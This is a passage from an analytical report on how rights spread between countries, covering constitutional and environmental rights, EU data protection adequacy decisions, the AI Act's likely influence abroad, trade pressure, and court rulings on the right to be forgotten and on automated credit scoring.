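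Elkins, Ginsburg and Simmons tested whether countries that had ratified the Covenant included more of its rights in their new constitutions. They measured what share of 52 Covenant rights appeared in each of 626 constitutions from 192 countries, controlling for the period, a long-run trend and the content of the country's previous constitution. The share was 8 percentage points higher, or about four more rights, in the new constitutions of countries that had ratified. In another version of the model, based on comparisons within each country, the estimated effect was 12 points. The 1965 constitutions of countries that later ratified were no closer to the Covenant than those of other countries.

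Versteeg reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Law versus Norms*. She analysed 103 rights in 188 countries over 61 years and found that human rights treaties had a limited effect on national bills of rights, and that ratification sometimes led to fewer rights.

Her thesis contains a similar test and shows where such a result comes from. She added to the spatial lag model a variable that equals 1 if a country has ratified a treaty containing the right. The Covenant's estimated effect was zero, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points a year. The only global treaty with a clear effect was the protocol on abolishing the death penalty, which raised the yearly chance of a constitutional ban by 2 to 2.4 percentage points. Ratifying the American Convention on Human Rights lowered the chance of adopting the rights in it by 0.7 percentage points. A government may see no need to add a right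 to its constitution when a treaty already guarantees it.

The studies disagree partly because Elkins and his co-authors looked at constitutions only in the year a country wrote them, whereas Versteeg's data also include all the years in which nothing happened. This makes her yearly effects smaller, but it probably doesn't explain an estimate of zero. If a country writes a new constitution every 20 years, an effect of 8 points per constitution comes to at least 0.4 points a year. That is twice her standard error, so she would have had a fair chance of detecting it.

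The choice of comparison probably matters more. Suppose a dictatorship falls, and the new government ratifies the Covenant in its first year and writes a constitution in its third, with a long list of rights, some from the Covenant and some not. In the model of Elkins and his co-authors, the additional Covenant rights count towards the effect of ratification. In Versteeg's, the constant for that country and year absorbs the new government's general enthusiasm for rights, so ratification counts as having an effect only if the Covenant's rights did better than the others. The check on the 1965 constitutions doesn't settle the matter, because the change of government came later.

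Both results can therefore be correct. Countries that ratify the Covenant later write constitutions that include more of its rights, but ratification may not be the reason. Versteeg's null result is also consistent with the finding about the Declaration. Her model includes a constant for each right in each year, which removes from her estimates any influence that a text has equally on all countries, whether or not they have ratified anything.

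Differences in coding may contribute a little. The database that Versteeg and her co-authors use counts a treaty's rights only if the constitution lists them. The European Convention on Human Rights therefore counts as part of the United Kingdom's constitution, because a statute reproduces its text, but not as part of Austria's, which incorporates it by reference. *Empirical research in comparative constitutional law* (Petersen and Chatziathanasiou, 2022) calls this distinction arbitrary and argues that it understates the influence of treaties. This probably affects few countries. Of 655 constitutions that Elkins, Ginsburg and Simmons checked, 43 referred to a specific human rights treaty, and only eight did so outside the preamble.

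### Neighbours and the right to a healthy environment

Studies conflict on whether countries follow their neighbours in adopting environmental rights. The political scientist Joshua Gellers found no regional effect in a 2012 study, but a 2013 study reported robust diffusion among nearby countries.

Versteeg's estimates suggest how such a conflict could arise. Over all rights and years, she found no effect of sharing a border. But when she looked separately at 13 rights, including minority rights, consumer rights and the right to a healthy environment, adoption by all of a country's neighbours raised its yearly chance of adoption by 0.9 percentage points. For all rights together, the effect of neighbours also changed over time, from about −1.3 points before 1989 to 2.2 points afterwards.

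A study of environmental rights weighted toward the 1970s and 1980s could therefore find no regional copying, while one dominated by the 1990s could find a lot. The definition of a neighbour may also matter, since countries in the same region often don't share a border. Versteeg did not estimate the effect for the environmental right alone, so this is only a possible explanation for the different results.

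In a later global analysis, Gellers found that domestic politics and international norms did more than material interests to explain which countries adopted environmental rights. This is hard to compare with Versteeg's results because her model includes a constant for each country and year, which absorbs the effect of domestic politics. That effect could be large without showing up in any of her coefficients. Elsewhere in the thesis, she found that the content of constitutions was only weakly related to the needs and values of the societies that wrote them. Domestic politics could still matter, since a right may enter a constitution because a well-placed group of drafters wanted it, even if most of the population had no strong view.

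Gellers also compared Nepal with Sri Lanka. Nepal put a right to a clean environment in its 2007 interim constitution, while Sri Lanka's constitution only makes environmental protection a directive principle. Both countries are in South Asia, so regional influence alone cannot explain the difference. In a paired comparison, a researcher can look at who drafted the text and what they had read, which isn't possible in a regression on 188 countries. But any two countries differ in many ways, so the researcher has to judge which difference mattered.

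### How far the correlations show causes

Petersen and Chatziathanasiou, two constitutional lawyers, reviewed the statistical literature on constitutions and concluded that much of it cannot support firm causal claims. Their main concern is omitted-variable bias, in which an unmeasured factor influences both of the things being correlated. Medical trials avoid this problem by assigning treatments at random, but researchers cannot do the same with constitutions. They control for other factors instead, and some of the most important are hard to measure. For example, studies often use the percentage of Catholics, Protestants and Muslims in a country's population as a stand-in for its culture.

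The concern clearly applies to the link between countries with the same religion. Two Catholic countries may both protect the unborn in their constitutions because their voters and bishops hold similar views, even if neither country's drafters read the other's constitution.

Petersen and Chatziathanasiou are fairly lenient with Goderis and Versteeg because the 2014 paper claims only correlations. Versteeg's thesis went further and argued that the results seem to represent "a true diffusion effect", since they barely changed in several additional tests. She gave each country a separate constant in each year for each group of rights, in case a country was becoming more likely to adopt, say, social rights but not other rights. She gave each right a separate constant in each year for each region, in case an event affected one region more than the rest. She also lengthened the delay between one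 country's adoption and another's to as much as five years, because some countries take much longer than others to draft a constitution.

These tests rule out many alternative explanations, more than the general critique might suggest. But they can't rule out the influence of an event that affects one legal family and only some rights. The end of communism, for example, affected countries with a socialist legal origin. It transformed the case for a right to private property but had less bearing on the right to an interpreter at trial. Versteeg's regional test would account for much of this effect, since many of those countries are close together. It would account for less of a similar effect in the English and French legal families, which are spread over several continents.

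Ginsburg and Versteeg used shared language and religion as signs of learning and emulation in a paper on why countries let courts strike down legislation. In their review, Petersen and Chatziathanasiou object that drafters are more likely to borrow from prestigious constitutions, whatever language they are in. This is the reviewers' sharpest criticism of how researchers infer mechanisms. It also applies to the studies of rights, though the reviewers allow that religion might matter more for rights than for the design of courts.

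The only explanation for which Ginsburg and Versteeg found robust support is that governments adopt this kind of judicial review when they fear losing power and want courts to protect them afterwards. They found no support for diffusion. The reviewers caution that a non-significant result doesn't prove there is no effect. Still, the finding raises the possibility that countries copy the text of rights more readily than the institutions that enforce them.

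Petersen and Chatziathanasiou are more favourable to the study of the Universal Declaration. They note that it compared rights inside the Declaration with rights outside it, and they see no obvious third factor that could have affected both the Declaration and later constitutions. This seems too generous, because Elkins and colleagues described such a factor in their 2017 draft, the wartime ideas about rights that were already changing constitutions in 1943.

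The link to legal origin holds up best against the critique. It appears in every period, in rich and poor countries, and in six of the seven groups of rights that Versteeg examined separately. It also held up in her tests for regional shocks. The finding that copying is concentrated in first constitutions is similarly credible, because a rival explanation would have to account for why countries resemble their partners much more closely then than later. The effect of a shared aid donor was probably real during the Cold War but is of little use for forecasting now. It remains unclear whether ratifying a treaty changes a constitution, and the labels for the mechanisms are mostly interpretation.

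All of these studies count only the rights written in a constitution's text. Germany's constitution, for example, has no general right to a fair trial like the one in the European Convention, but its Constitutional Court protects much the same right under the principle of the rule of law. If courts often protect rights that the text omits, the models miss some diffusion.

### Applying the results to statutes

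Data protection rights and AI rights spread mainly through statutes, so the constitutional results apply to them only in part. Versteeg's 108 rights include one on the privacy of personal data, which she analysed in a group of about 20 rights to life, liberty and privacy. Legal origin again had the largest effect on this group, at 2.4 points. This was also the only group in which countries followed their aid donors' constitutions, with an effect of 1.2 points. These results don't show how the data right itself spread, because the group also includes the bans on slavery and torture.

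The constitutional evidence is likely to be most misleading about export competition. Versteeg found no general tendency for countries to copy the rights of those they compete with for export markets, although there was an effect for fair trial rights, for the group that includes environmental rights, and among states founded after 1955. A new constitutional right rarely wins a country any customers, but passing a particular kind of data protection statute can earn it an adequacy decision, which brings direct commercial benefits. Competition could therefore matter for data protection even though it mattered little for constitutions.

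Statutes are also harder to study in this way. Versteeg could give each country its own constant in each year because she observed up to 108 rights per country and year. A researcher who records only whether a country has a data protection law has one observation per country and year, which the constant would absorb completely. The researcher therefore loses the best protection against mistaking a general change in a country, such as democratisation or the growth of its software industry, for the influence of its neighbours.

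One solution would be to divide each law into its provisions, such as the rights to see one's data, have it deleted and contest an automated decision. Researchers could then test whether a country that passes a privacy law chooses the same provisions as its trading partners or countries with related legal systems. This would also capture revisions to existing laws and help distinguish countries that chose the right to contest from those that got it as part of a package. A country that copied the whole GDPR would match its European partners on nearly every provision, so the match on automated decisions would be weak evidence of demand for that right.

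## Case studies of trade pressure

Trade pressure is easier to study in data protection than in constitutions, because negotiations over adequacy decisions leave dated records of what each government changed.

### How an adequacy decision works

A company needs a legal basis to send personal data out of the EU. Saluste (2025), in *Cross-Border 'Data Adequacy' Frameworks under GATS Article VII*, describes three: an adequacy decision for the destination country, safeguards that the companies arrange themselves, and exceptions for particular situations. The usual safeguards are standard contractual clauses, which the European sender and the foreign recipient both sign, and binding corporate rules, which cover only transfers within one corporate group. An adequacy decision makes these safeguards unnecessary. It generally covers every organisation in the country, although Canada's applies only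 to commercial organisations.

The European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* page lists four steps in the procedure. The Commission proposes a decision, the European Data Protection Board (made up of the national regulators) gives an opinion, representatives of the member states approve the proposal, and the Commission adopts it. For Brazil this took less than five months. According to the policy database Digital Policy Alert, the Commission opened the procedure on 5 September 2025, the Board gave its opinion on 4 November, and the decision took effect on 28 January 2026. But Brazil had passed its data protection law in 2018, so the reward came more than seven years after the reform.

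The EU's standard for sending personal data abroad has become stricter. Before 1995, many European countries let data leave only for places with equivalent protection, and the EU's 1995 directive required "adequate" protection as a compromise. In 2015 the CJEU held that adequate means "essentially equivalent". According to *The European General Data Protection Regulation*, a 2018 article on the spread of privacy standards, a foreign law must contain the core European principles and the country must enforce them, but the law need not match the European one point by point. The article distinguishes these core principles from additional ones that matter only for some kinds of processing. The European regulators' guidance puts automated decisions in the additional group, so a country's rules on them are not central to the test.

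A government might change its law to obtain an adequacy decision because one statute can replace much private paperwork. If 400 call-centre firms each serve ten European clients, the decision removes the need for safeguards in 4,000 business relationships. Chander and Schwartz argue in *Privacy and/or Trade* that divergent privacy rules favour the largest international companies, so small firms probably gain the most. The incentive continues after the decision because the Commission reviews adequacy decisions periodically and can withdraw them.

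But few countries have received an adequacy decision. Saluste counts 15 jurisdictions with one, and Brazil makes 16. Seven of these are in Europe, including Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man. Greenleaf counted 172 jurisdictions with a data protection law in March 2025. About 140 of them are outside the EU and its three closest partners, and only about one in nine of those has an adequacy decision. Others may have legislated in the hope of getting one, but receiving a decision can't explain most of the spread of these laws.

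### Bargaining over the standard

Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who named the Brussels effect in 2012, described it as unilateral. The EU regulates its own market, and companies elsewhere follow its rules because they can't afford to leave that market or to make a separate version of their products for it. Schwartz (2019), in *Global Data Privacy*, tested this account against the EU's dealings with the United States and Japan and concluded that the EU had mostly bargained with them.

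In the 1990s the US government wanted internet companies to regulate themselves, and a general privacy law had little chance in Congress. The EU could have blocked data transfers, at great cost to its own economy. In early 1998 the chief American negotiator, David Aaron, had the idea of letting individual companies opt in to a set of privacy principles. About 4,500 had joined the resulting scheme, Safe Harbor, by 2015, when the CJEU struck it down over American surveillance. A second scheme, the Privacy Shield, kept the same seven principles but strengthened their enforcement. The court struck it down in 2020, and a third scheme has been in place since 2023. The United States still has no general privacy statute.

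Schwartz's evidence of bargaining is convincing, but it doesn't rule out pressure. Negotiators accept terms partly because of what will happen if the talks fail, and Schwartz agrees that the power to block data gave the EU leverage. The American case mainly shows that both sides have leverage, because the more data a country exchanges with the EU, the more both stand to lose.

This may explain why the Commission has sometimes approved weak laws. Mc Cullagh (2024), in *A critical evaluation of the evolution of EU data protection adequacy assessments*, compared successful decisions with failed applications. She found that four parts of the assessment had a basis in law and had become more demanding over time, but that the Commission also routinely treated trade as another, unwritten part, which led it to adopt deficient decisions. The published version, *EU adequacy assessments* (2025), concludes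 that the process is now more robust but that the Commission still applies it inconsistently. Open Rights Group (2026), a British campaign group, made a related complaint that the Commission had taken most of the UK government's arguments at face value in the draft renewal of the UK's adequacy decision.

If the EU gives important trading partners easier terms, countries that trade more with it will not necessarily adopt more of its rules. A mid-sized economy may face the strongest pressure because it needs the European market but is not important enough to win exceptions.

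The terms are also hard for outsiders to compare. Commission officials told Saluste that they can combine a country's own law with other safeguards when that law alone is not enough. This option is not apparent from the GDPR, and the Commission has discussed it only with countries already in talks. No member of the World Trade Organization, including the EU, has notified the organisation of its adequacy decisions.

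Other countries have copied the test. Chander and Schwartz found adequacy standards in the laws of 61 countries outside the EU. An exporter in Brazil may therefore have to consider whether Japan, as well as Europe, thinks Brazilian law is good enough. This gives governments another reason to have some data protection law, but not necessarily the European version, because the 61 countries apply their tests differently. IAPP describes assessments by national regulators as "technical, diplomatic and closed", so researchers will struggle to find out what determined the outcomes.

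### Japan

Japan is probably the best case for trade leverage. In 2014 Greenleaf called its privacy law an "illusion of protection", with easily manipulated exceptions and no evidence of enforcement. In 2015 the legislature amended the law to widen the definition of sensitive data, strengthen individual rights, restrict data exports and give the regulator more power. Talks with the EU on an adequacy decision began in January 2017. The two sides announced the outcome in July 2018, on the day they signed a major trade agreement, and the EU adopted the decision in January 2019.

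The dates complicate this story. In *The EU's Digital Footprint*, Zhang (2025) compared Japanese and EU law on 28 points, such as purpose limitation (using data only for the stated purpose) and breach notification. Japan adopted three EU elements by 2005, another 12 by 2016 and two more by 2022, so 15 of the 17 came before the adequacy talks started.

Japan may have been preparing for those talks. Its negotiations with the EU over the trade agreement began in 2013 and covered data flows. Zhang reports that the government intended the export restrictions and the independent regulator partly to meet EU requirements. A government report had treated the EU's directive as a policy target as early as 1998. The prospect of a decision may have done more to change Japanese law than the negotiation itself.

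The negotiation produced legally binding Supplementary Rules, but some of their protections cover only data from the EU. For example, they treat trade union membership as sensitive in a file that a Japanese company receives from Lyon, but not in its file on a union member in Osaka. Trade pressure clearly caused this change, but it gave new protection to Europeans and not to people in Japan.

Zhang attributes Japan's convergence mainly to socialisation, in which officials absorb foreign norms through long contact. In this report's terms, socialisation is a mixture of learning and emulation. For example, the chair of Japan's data protection commission had served on the expert group that drafted the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines. But Zhang also counts the trade negotiations as evidence of socialisation, and they could equally be evidence of competition or coercion. The meetings would look the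 same whether European officials persuaded their Japanese counterparts or the Japanese officials wanted what the Europeans could offer.

Japan's case is also weak evidence that trade spreads the right to contest. Zhang lists restrictions on automated decisions among the distinctive elements of EU law, but they are not among the 28 points compared. Japan obtained its adequacy decision without enacting a general right of this kind.

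### Singapore and local conditions

Singapore had similar reasons to follow the EU. It is rich, depends on trade and is the EU's largest trading partner in Southeast Asia. In 2002 a government advisory committee warned that an earlier e-commerce code had ignored the EU's rules on data transfers, which could put Singapore's businesses at a disadvantage. Hong Kong, a close rival, had passed a privacy law in 1996.

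The committee responded with a voluntary code. Zhang finds four new EU elements in it, three more in the Personal Data Protection Act of 2012 and two in the 2020 amendments. A voluntary code isn't adoption in the sense used here, so Singapore adopted nothing until 2012, ten years after the warning. It has no EU adequacy decision. Zhang concludes that competition was the main mechanism, because the government took the elements that helped Singapore become a trusted data hub and left out much of the rest. Cooperation with the EU intensified after 2010, but the number of new elements did not rise.

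These counts somewhat exaggerate the contrast with Japan because they include only new elements, and a country that already shares much of the European approach has fewer left to adopt. Singapore's 2002 code, for example, already contained rights to see and correct one's data, so its count excludes them.

In a 2024 study of the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, which Zhang summarises, Gregory Corning argues more broadly against explanations based on the EU's market power. In Corning's account, the rapid spread of digital services created demand for regulation inside these countries, and the GDPR was then available as a template. Local politics and institutions shaped what each government took from it and how it applied the resulting law. On this view, the EU influenced the wording of the laws more than the decision to pass them.

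Corning's argument fits Singapore better than Japan, but the two explanations are compatible. A government can want a privacy law for domestic reasons and still add a restriction on data exports because the Commission will look for one. The disagreement is about how much of the law governments would have left out without the EU.

### What a counterfactual would need to show

The effect of leverage on a country's law is

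L = Pr(adopts | reward on offer, S) − Pr(adopts | no reward, S),

where S again stands for everything else that affects the choice, including domestic demand. The EU has offered adequacy decisions to the whole world since the 1990s, so nobody has observed the second term directly.

Zhang compares Japan with Singapore, two countries alike in wealth and in their ties to the EU. This suits a study of why their responses differed, but it does not test the effect of leverage, because both countries had much to gain from adequacy. Such a test needs countries that had similar domestic reasons to legislate but stood to gain different amounts, such as two neighbours with equally digital economies, only one of which sells data services to Europe.

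Researchers could also compare provisions within the same law. If leverage matters, governments should be more likely to adopt provisions that the Commission examines than equally popular ones that it ignores. Japan's Supplementary Rules are almost an ideal example, since they cover only European data and it is hard to think of a reason for that other than a European demand.

Failed applications would also help show why governments passed these laws. A government that repealed or neglected its law after a refusal probably wanted the reward, while one that kept strengthening it must have had other reasons. Burkina Faso would be worth studying because it did not get a decision even though its law had some similarities with Argentina's.

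### Companies and legislatures

To show a de facto Brussels effect, researchers need evidence that companies follow EU rules where no law requires it. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites a finding that 58% of popular websites offered American users the GDPR's rights to delete their data and to move it elsewhere. To show a de jure effect, researchers need evidence that a foreign legislature adopted a similar rule at least partly because of the EU.

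Bradford proposed that exporters already complying with EU rules lobby their own governments to impose the same rules on domestic rivals. Schwartz found that neither Japan nor the United States had followed this sequence. The Safe Harbor negotiations, for example, began before American companies had much experience of European data protection. Siegmann and Anderljung found only one clearly reported example for any EU regulation, an environmental audit scheme that served as the model for an international standard in 1996. That standard was for companies and was not a foreign statute. The heads of Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft have all called for an American law like the GDPR, so far without success.

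Siegmann and Anderljung also set out when a company will sell its EU-compliant product elsewhere. In simplified form, it does so if

R_c − V_c > R_n − V_n − F_n − D.

R_c and R_n are revenues outside the EU from the compliant and non-compliant products, and V_c and V_n are their running compliance costs. F_n is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules with a separate product, and D is the cost of maintaining two versions.

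For a chatbot that has to introduce itself as a machine, nearly all of these costs are close to zero. The provider can easily add one sentence for all its users or only for those in Europe, so the decision depends on whether customers elsewhere like the disclosure, or would resent finding out that only Europeans get it. If a company had to retrain a model to comply, by contrast, D would be large and one global version would be more attractive.

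### The 2022 forecast for the AI Act

Siegmann and Anderljung applied this reasoning to the Commission's draft AI Act and expected parts of it to produce both forms of the Brussels effect. The table compares their forecasts for the parts closest to AI rights with the situation in late 2026.

| Part of the AI Act | Forecast for companies abroad | Forecast for foreign laws | Position in late 2026 |
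|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for credit scoring | Probably no effect, because the market is regional | Possible, if the requirements become a global standard | Apply from December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for hiring and managing workers | Plausible | As above | Apply from December 2027 |
| Chatbot disclosure | Likely for some companies, but perhaps weak | Unclear, and California may deserve the credit | Applies since August 2026 |
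| Rewards for countries with equivalent laws | Not applicable | Implausible | The Act has no such reward |

The forecast is hard to score because it gives no probabilities and its wording on chatbot disclosure is inconsistent. It describes the effect on companies as a "modest chance", "very weak" and "likely for some", and almost any outcome would fit one of these. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules, so companies have had no legal duty to comply with them in Europe, let alone a reason to extend compliance to other markets. The disclosure rule has applied for only four months.

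More has happened in foreign legislatures. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets special duties for "high-impact" systems, and in December 2024 Brazil's Senate passed a bill that also sorts systems by risk. Both fit the forecast that EU rules would influence foreign laws. But as Siegmann and Anderljung warned, similar laws alone don't prove influence. Their best evidence comes from Brazil, where the legislator responsible for an earlier AI bill called the EU's efforts the main inspiration for proposed changes.

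Any country that copies the EU's high-risk rules before December 2027 will do so without seeing how they work in practice. It would be emulating the EU, or relying on its reputation for careful drafting, and such copying could stop quickly if the EU weakened or delayed its rules again.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought other countries would probably introduce similar machine disclosure duties, but that "California effect" would be the better name because California passed a law on undisclosed bots in 2018. Anyone who later counts such laws therefore can't attribute all of them to European influence.

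### The missing reward for AI rights

Siegmann and Anderljung considered it implausible that the EU would use market access to make foreign governments copy the AI Act, because the draft had no equivalence clause. They were right about the feature that matters most here, since the final Act has no equivalence clause that rewards a foreign country for giving its own residents similar rights.

The closest equivalent is a mutual recognition agreement, under which two countries accept each other's product tests. This could save a foreign manufacturer of high-risk systems some money. But a country qualifies by having competent testing bodies, so it could do so without letting anyone contest a decision.

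The strongest trade incentive behind data protection is therefore missing for stand-alone AI rights. The right to contest is partly an exception, because it can spread as part of a data protection law that a country passes to win an adequacy decision. But that incentive is weak if the Commission will approve a country that lacks the right, as it did with Japan.

The EU could still use trade talks to promote its AI rules informally. According to Duball's *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement*, Brazil's adequacy decision was part of a broader trade partnership. In a joint statement published by the European Commission (2026), the two sides said the arrangement would be a basis for closer work on the global debate about AI. They promised to cooperate, but the statement doesn't oblige Brazil to pass any legislation.

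### Trade pressure against digital rules

Trade can also discourage new rights. Chander and Schwartz describe an American model that puts trade before privacy, using free trade agreements to strictly limit privacy measures that might interfere with data flows. For example, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, restricts governments' ability to limit cross-border data transfers and bars them from demanding a company's source code as a condition of selling software. Neither clause prevents a country from requiring human review or requiring chatbots to identify themselves. The source-code clause comes closest to conflicting with the right to contest, but it lets regulators and courts obtain code for a specific investigation. Giving a loan applicant an understandable explanation doesn't normally require the code.

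The American demands of 2025 were broader but less binding. On 25 August President Trump threatened to impose additional tariffs and chip export restrictions on countries that kept digital taxes, digital services legislation or digital markets regulation. The threat didn't mention AI rights, and it created no legal obligation for anyone, including the United States.

Four days earlier, the EU and the United States had agreed in a joint statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU also confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which charge online services for the traffic they generate. The statement did not define an unjustified barrier or mention the AI Act, so each side could claim its own reading was correct. In November, South Korea and the United States promised in a joint fact sheet that Korean laws on digital services would not discriminate against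 American companies. A disclosure rule that applies to all chatbot providers, Korean or foreign, would be consistent with that promise.

In a joint statement with the United States in July 2025, Indonesia agreed, as a trade concession, to recognise the US as a country with adequate data protection under Indonesian law. A trade negotiation thus settled the result of an adequacy test. Mc Cullagh argues that trade has also influenced the European Commission's adequacy decisions. If other governments make similar concessions, the 61 national tests that Chander and Schwartz found will put less pressure on countries without strong privacy laws.

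None of these texts prohibits either of the two AI rights. But a threat can work without a clause. A government might quietly drop a bill to avoid a dispute, and researchers who count only adopted laws would miss it. Such influence is also hard to detect when a law is delayed. The EU attributed the postponement of its high-risk rules to late standards and unprepared national authorities. Those reasons are plausible by themselves, but the EU was also under American pressure over its digital rules at the time.

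American companies have more reason to ask their government for help against taxes and platform regulation than against a required AI disclosure at the start of a chat. The right to contest automated decisions is a more likely target, because each challenge can require a trained employee to review a decision that the company automated to save labour.

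## Court rulings as a route for new rights

Courts can change people's rights without a new statute or a trade negotiation. Judges sometimes read a new right into an older text, as when they decide that a right to life includes a right to clean air, and sometimes they borrow reasoning from a court abroad. They can also give force to a right that a legislature enacted long ago but hardly anyone has used. Reading in a new right is a form of adoption. Giving force to an existing right doesn't add to the number of adoptions, though it may matter more to the people who hold the right.

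Pennsylvania's constitution has contained a right to clean air and pure water since 1971, but the clause lay largely dormant for forty years, according to *The Case for Environmental Human Rights*. In 2013 the state's Supreme Court treated the clause as fully enforceable and struck down major parts of a law meant to promote shale gas drilling. In 2017 the state lost another case, over how it had spent the proceeds from its public natural resources. A researcher who counted only changes to constitutional texts would record the 1971 clause but miss both rulings.

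### Environmental rights that judges found in older texts

India's constitution has an enforceable right to life but no environmental right. It has only a directive principle, added in 1976, that the state should protect the environment. In *Subhash Kumar v State of Bihar* (1991), the Supreme Court said that the right to life includes the enjoyment of pollution-free water and air. The man who brought the case lost because the judges concluded he was pursuing a private business grievance against a steel company. They didn't need the statement about clean water and air to decide the case, but Indian courts have relied on it many times since.

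The Philippines' 1987 constitution recognises a right to "a balanced and healthful ecology" but places it among state policies, outside the bill of rights. In *Oposa v Factoran* (1993), a group of children, represented by their parents, sued to make the government cancel the logging licences it had granted. A trial judge dismissed the claim. The Supreme Court reinstated it, holding that the right was enforceable despite its place in the text and that the children could sue for future generations as well as for themselves. The Court sent the case back for trial without cancelling any licences, and the families did not pursue it. *The Case for Environmental Human Rights* lists the Philippines among the countries where judges have ordered the protection of old forests, which overstates the ruling if it refers to this case.

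Pakistan's Supreme Court borrowed from India soon afterwards. In *Shehla Zia v WAPDA* (1994), residents of Islamabad objected to a planned electricity grid station because they feared its electromagnetic fields. Pakistan's constitution had no environmental right at the time. The judges cited Indian rulings on pollution, held that the rights to life and dignity cover a healthy environment, and had experts review the plan. The citations are better evidence of borrowing than a similar outcome alone would be. The Lahore High Court later went further by setting up a climate change commission in 2015. It dissolved the commission in 2018 after finding that it had met two-thirds of its goals.

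Courts in six countries regularly recognise an implied environmental right. Four of these countries, India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka, are in South Asia and have an English legal tradition. The other two are Guatemala and Panama. This fits Versteeg's finding that countries follow others of the same legal origin. But the four South Asian countries also have similar pollution, and judges in all of them let citizens sue in the public interest, so some of their courts might have reached the same result without reading each other's rulings.

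*The Case for Environmental Human Rights* estimates that about 136 countries had something like a potentially enforceable environmental right in 2021. The six countries added by court rulings are a small share of that total, but they include India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, where more than a fifth of the world's people live.

Higher courts can undo a lower court's recognition of a new right. Ireland's High Court found an environmental right in the constitution in 2017, but the Supreme Court later rejected it. In Nigeria, a judge ruled in 2005 that burning off waste gas in the Niger Delta violated residents' rights to life and dignity. The authorities never enforced the order, and other courts did not treat the ruling as a precedent.

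International courts have also taken up the right. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights recognised it in an advisory opinion in 2017 and applied it in a contested case in 2020. In July 2025 the court published a further opinion, requested by Chile and Colombia, in which it derived a right to a healthy climate from the right to a healthy environment. Later that month the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, answered the General Assembly's questions about climate change. It described the right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment as essential for enjoying other human rights, but did not clearly say whether customary law obliges every state to respect it.

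Neither 2025 opinion binds governments as a judgment binds the parties to a case. The opinions will probably enter national law mainly through judges who cite them when interpreting a constitution. If so, their effects should appear first in countries with assertive courts, such as Colombia and India, and may never appear in a count of constitutional texts.

### The right to be forgotten

Data protection is a clearer test of borrowing between courts because a single ruling made one of its rights famous. Mario Costeja González, a Spanish man, complained in 2010 that a Google search for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of his property to pay social security debts. In *Google Spain* (2014), the CJEU held that people can require a search engine to remove links from the results for their name if the linked information is inadequate, irrelevant or excessive. The search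 engine can refuse if the public's interest in finding the information is stronger, for example because the person plays a role in public life.

The newspaper could keep the notices online. The 1995 data protection directive, written before Google existed, gave people rights to have data erased and to object to its use, but it did not mention a right to be forgotten. The CJEU therefore read a new right into the directive.

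Judges outside the EU soon faced similar claims. Colombia's Constitutional Court considered *Google Spain* in 2015, in the case of a woman named in an old newspaper report about a crime of which she had never been convicted. It declined to hold Google responsible and instead ordered the newspaper to update the report and make it harder to find through a search for her name. In 2021 the Delhi High Court did order Google, as an interim measure, to remove from its results a judgment about a man who had been acquitted of drug charges.

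In Japan, a district court in Saitama expressly recognised a right to be forgotten in 2015, but a higher court overturned the decision. The Supreme Court then decided the case in 2017 without using the term. It allowed the removal of search results only where a person's privacy clearly outweighs the results' value, and it ruled against the man who had sued over reports of his arrest for a child prostitution offence. Brazil's Supreme Court went further in 2021, ruling that a general right to be forgotten is incompatible with the constitution. Argentina's Supreme Court rejected a television personality's claim against Google in 2022.

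The idea of a right to be forgotten spread much more widely than the right itself. *Google Spain* influenced the reasoning of Colombia's judges, but they chose a different remedy. Differences in how countries protect free speech probably explain much of the resistance to the right. The GDPR later put it into a statute as the right to erasure, and countries that copied the GDPR could adopt the right without a court ruling. Legislation has probably now spread the right further than *Google Spain* did.

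### SCHUFA and the meaning of a decision

Europe's rule on automated decisions had been EU law since 1995, but it still needed judges to interpret it. OQ's case over her SCHUFA score was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22 of the GDPR, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). OQ complained to the Hesse regulator in October 2018, and the regulator did not reject her complaint until June 2020. The German judges referred the question to the CJEU in October 2021, and the CJEU answered in December 2023.

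SCHUFA first tried to stop the case by arguing that judges could check only whether the regulator had handled the complaint properly, and that OQ had nothing left to win because SCHUFA had already erased the score. The CJEU rejected the first argument because a person is entitled to full judicial review of a regulator's decision. It rejected the second because the question before it was clearly relevant to the dispute. If the second argument had succeeded, a company could have avoided a precedent by deleting the data of anyone who sued.

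The Court justified its broad reading of "decision" by the rule's purpose, which is to protect people against the risks of automated evaluation, including discrimination. A narrow reading would have let companies avoid the rule by splitting the work between an agency that produces the score and a bank that acts on it.

Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that treating the score as a decision brought the agency itself under Article 22, whereas the obligation had previously seemed to fall on the lender. SCHUFA's best chance of an exception was a German statute on credit scores, but the referring judges had serious doubts about it because it regulated how scores are used, not how they are created. The CJEU left that question to them and added that a national law authorising such scores must require sound statistical methods, the correction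 of errors and protection against discrimination.

The ruling relied on the German judges' finding about how banks use scores, so other courts could accept the CJEU's interpretation and still find that a particular lender had not relied heavily on an applicant's score. The applicant would struggle to disprove this because banks don't publish their internal procedures.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the explanation owed

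A person who wants to contest a decision needs to know how the company reached it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled on the case of the Austrian phone customer, CK, whose operator had refused her a contract. Dun & Bradstreet Austria had run the credit check and told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed implied very good credit, although its check for the operator had found that she could not afford the contract.

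In October 2019 an Austrian federal court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the law by failing to explain the decision to CK or to justify withholding an explanation. The judgment was final, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had complied, even though it had given her no further information. CK went back to court, and the judges appointed an expert to determine what the company had to tell her.

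The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same method had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check that the answers were true. This would have revealed other people's data as well as the company's method.

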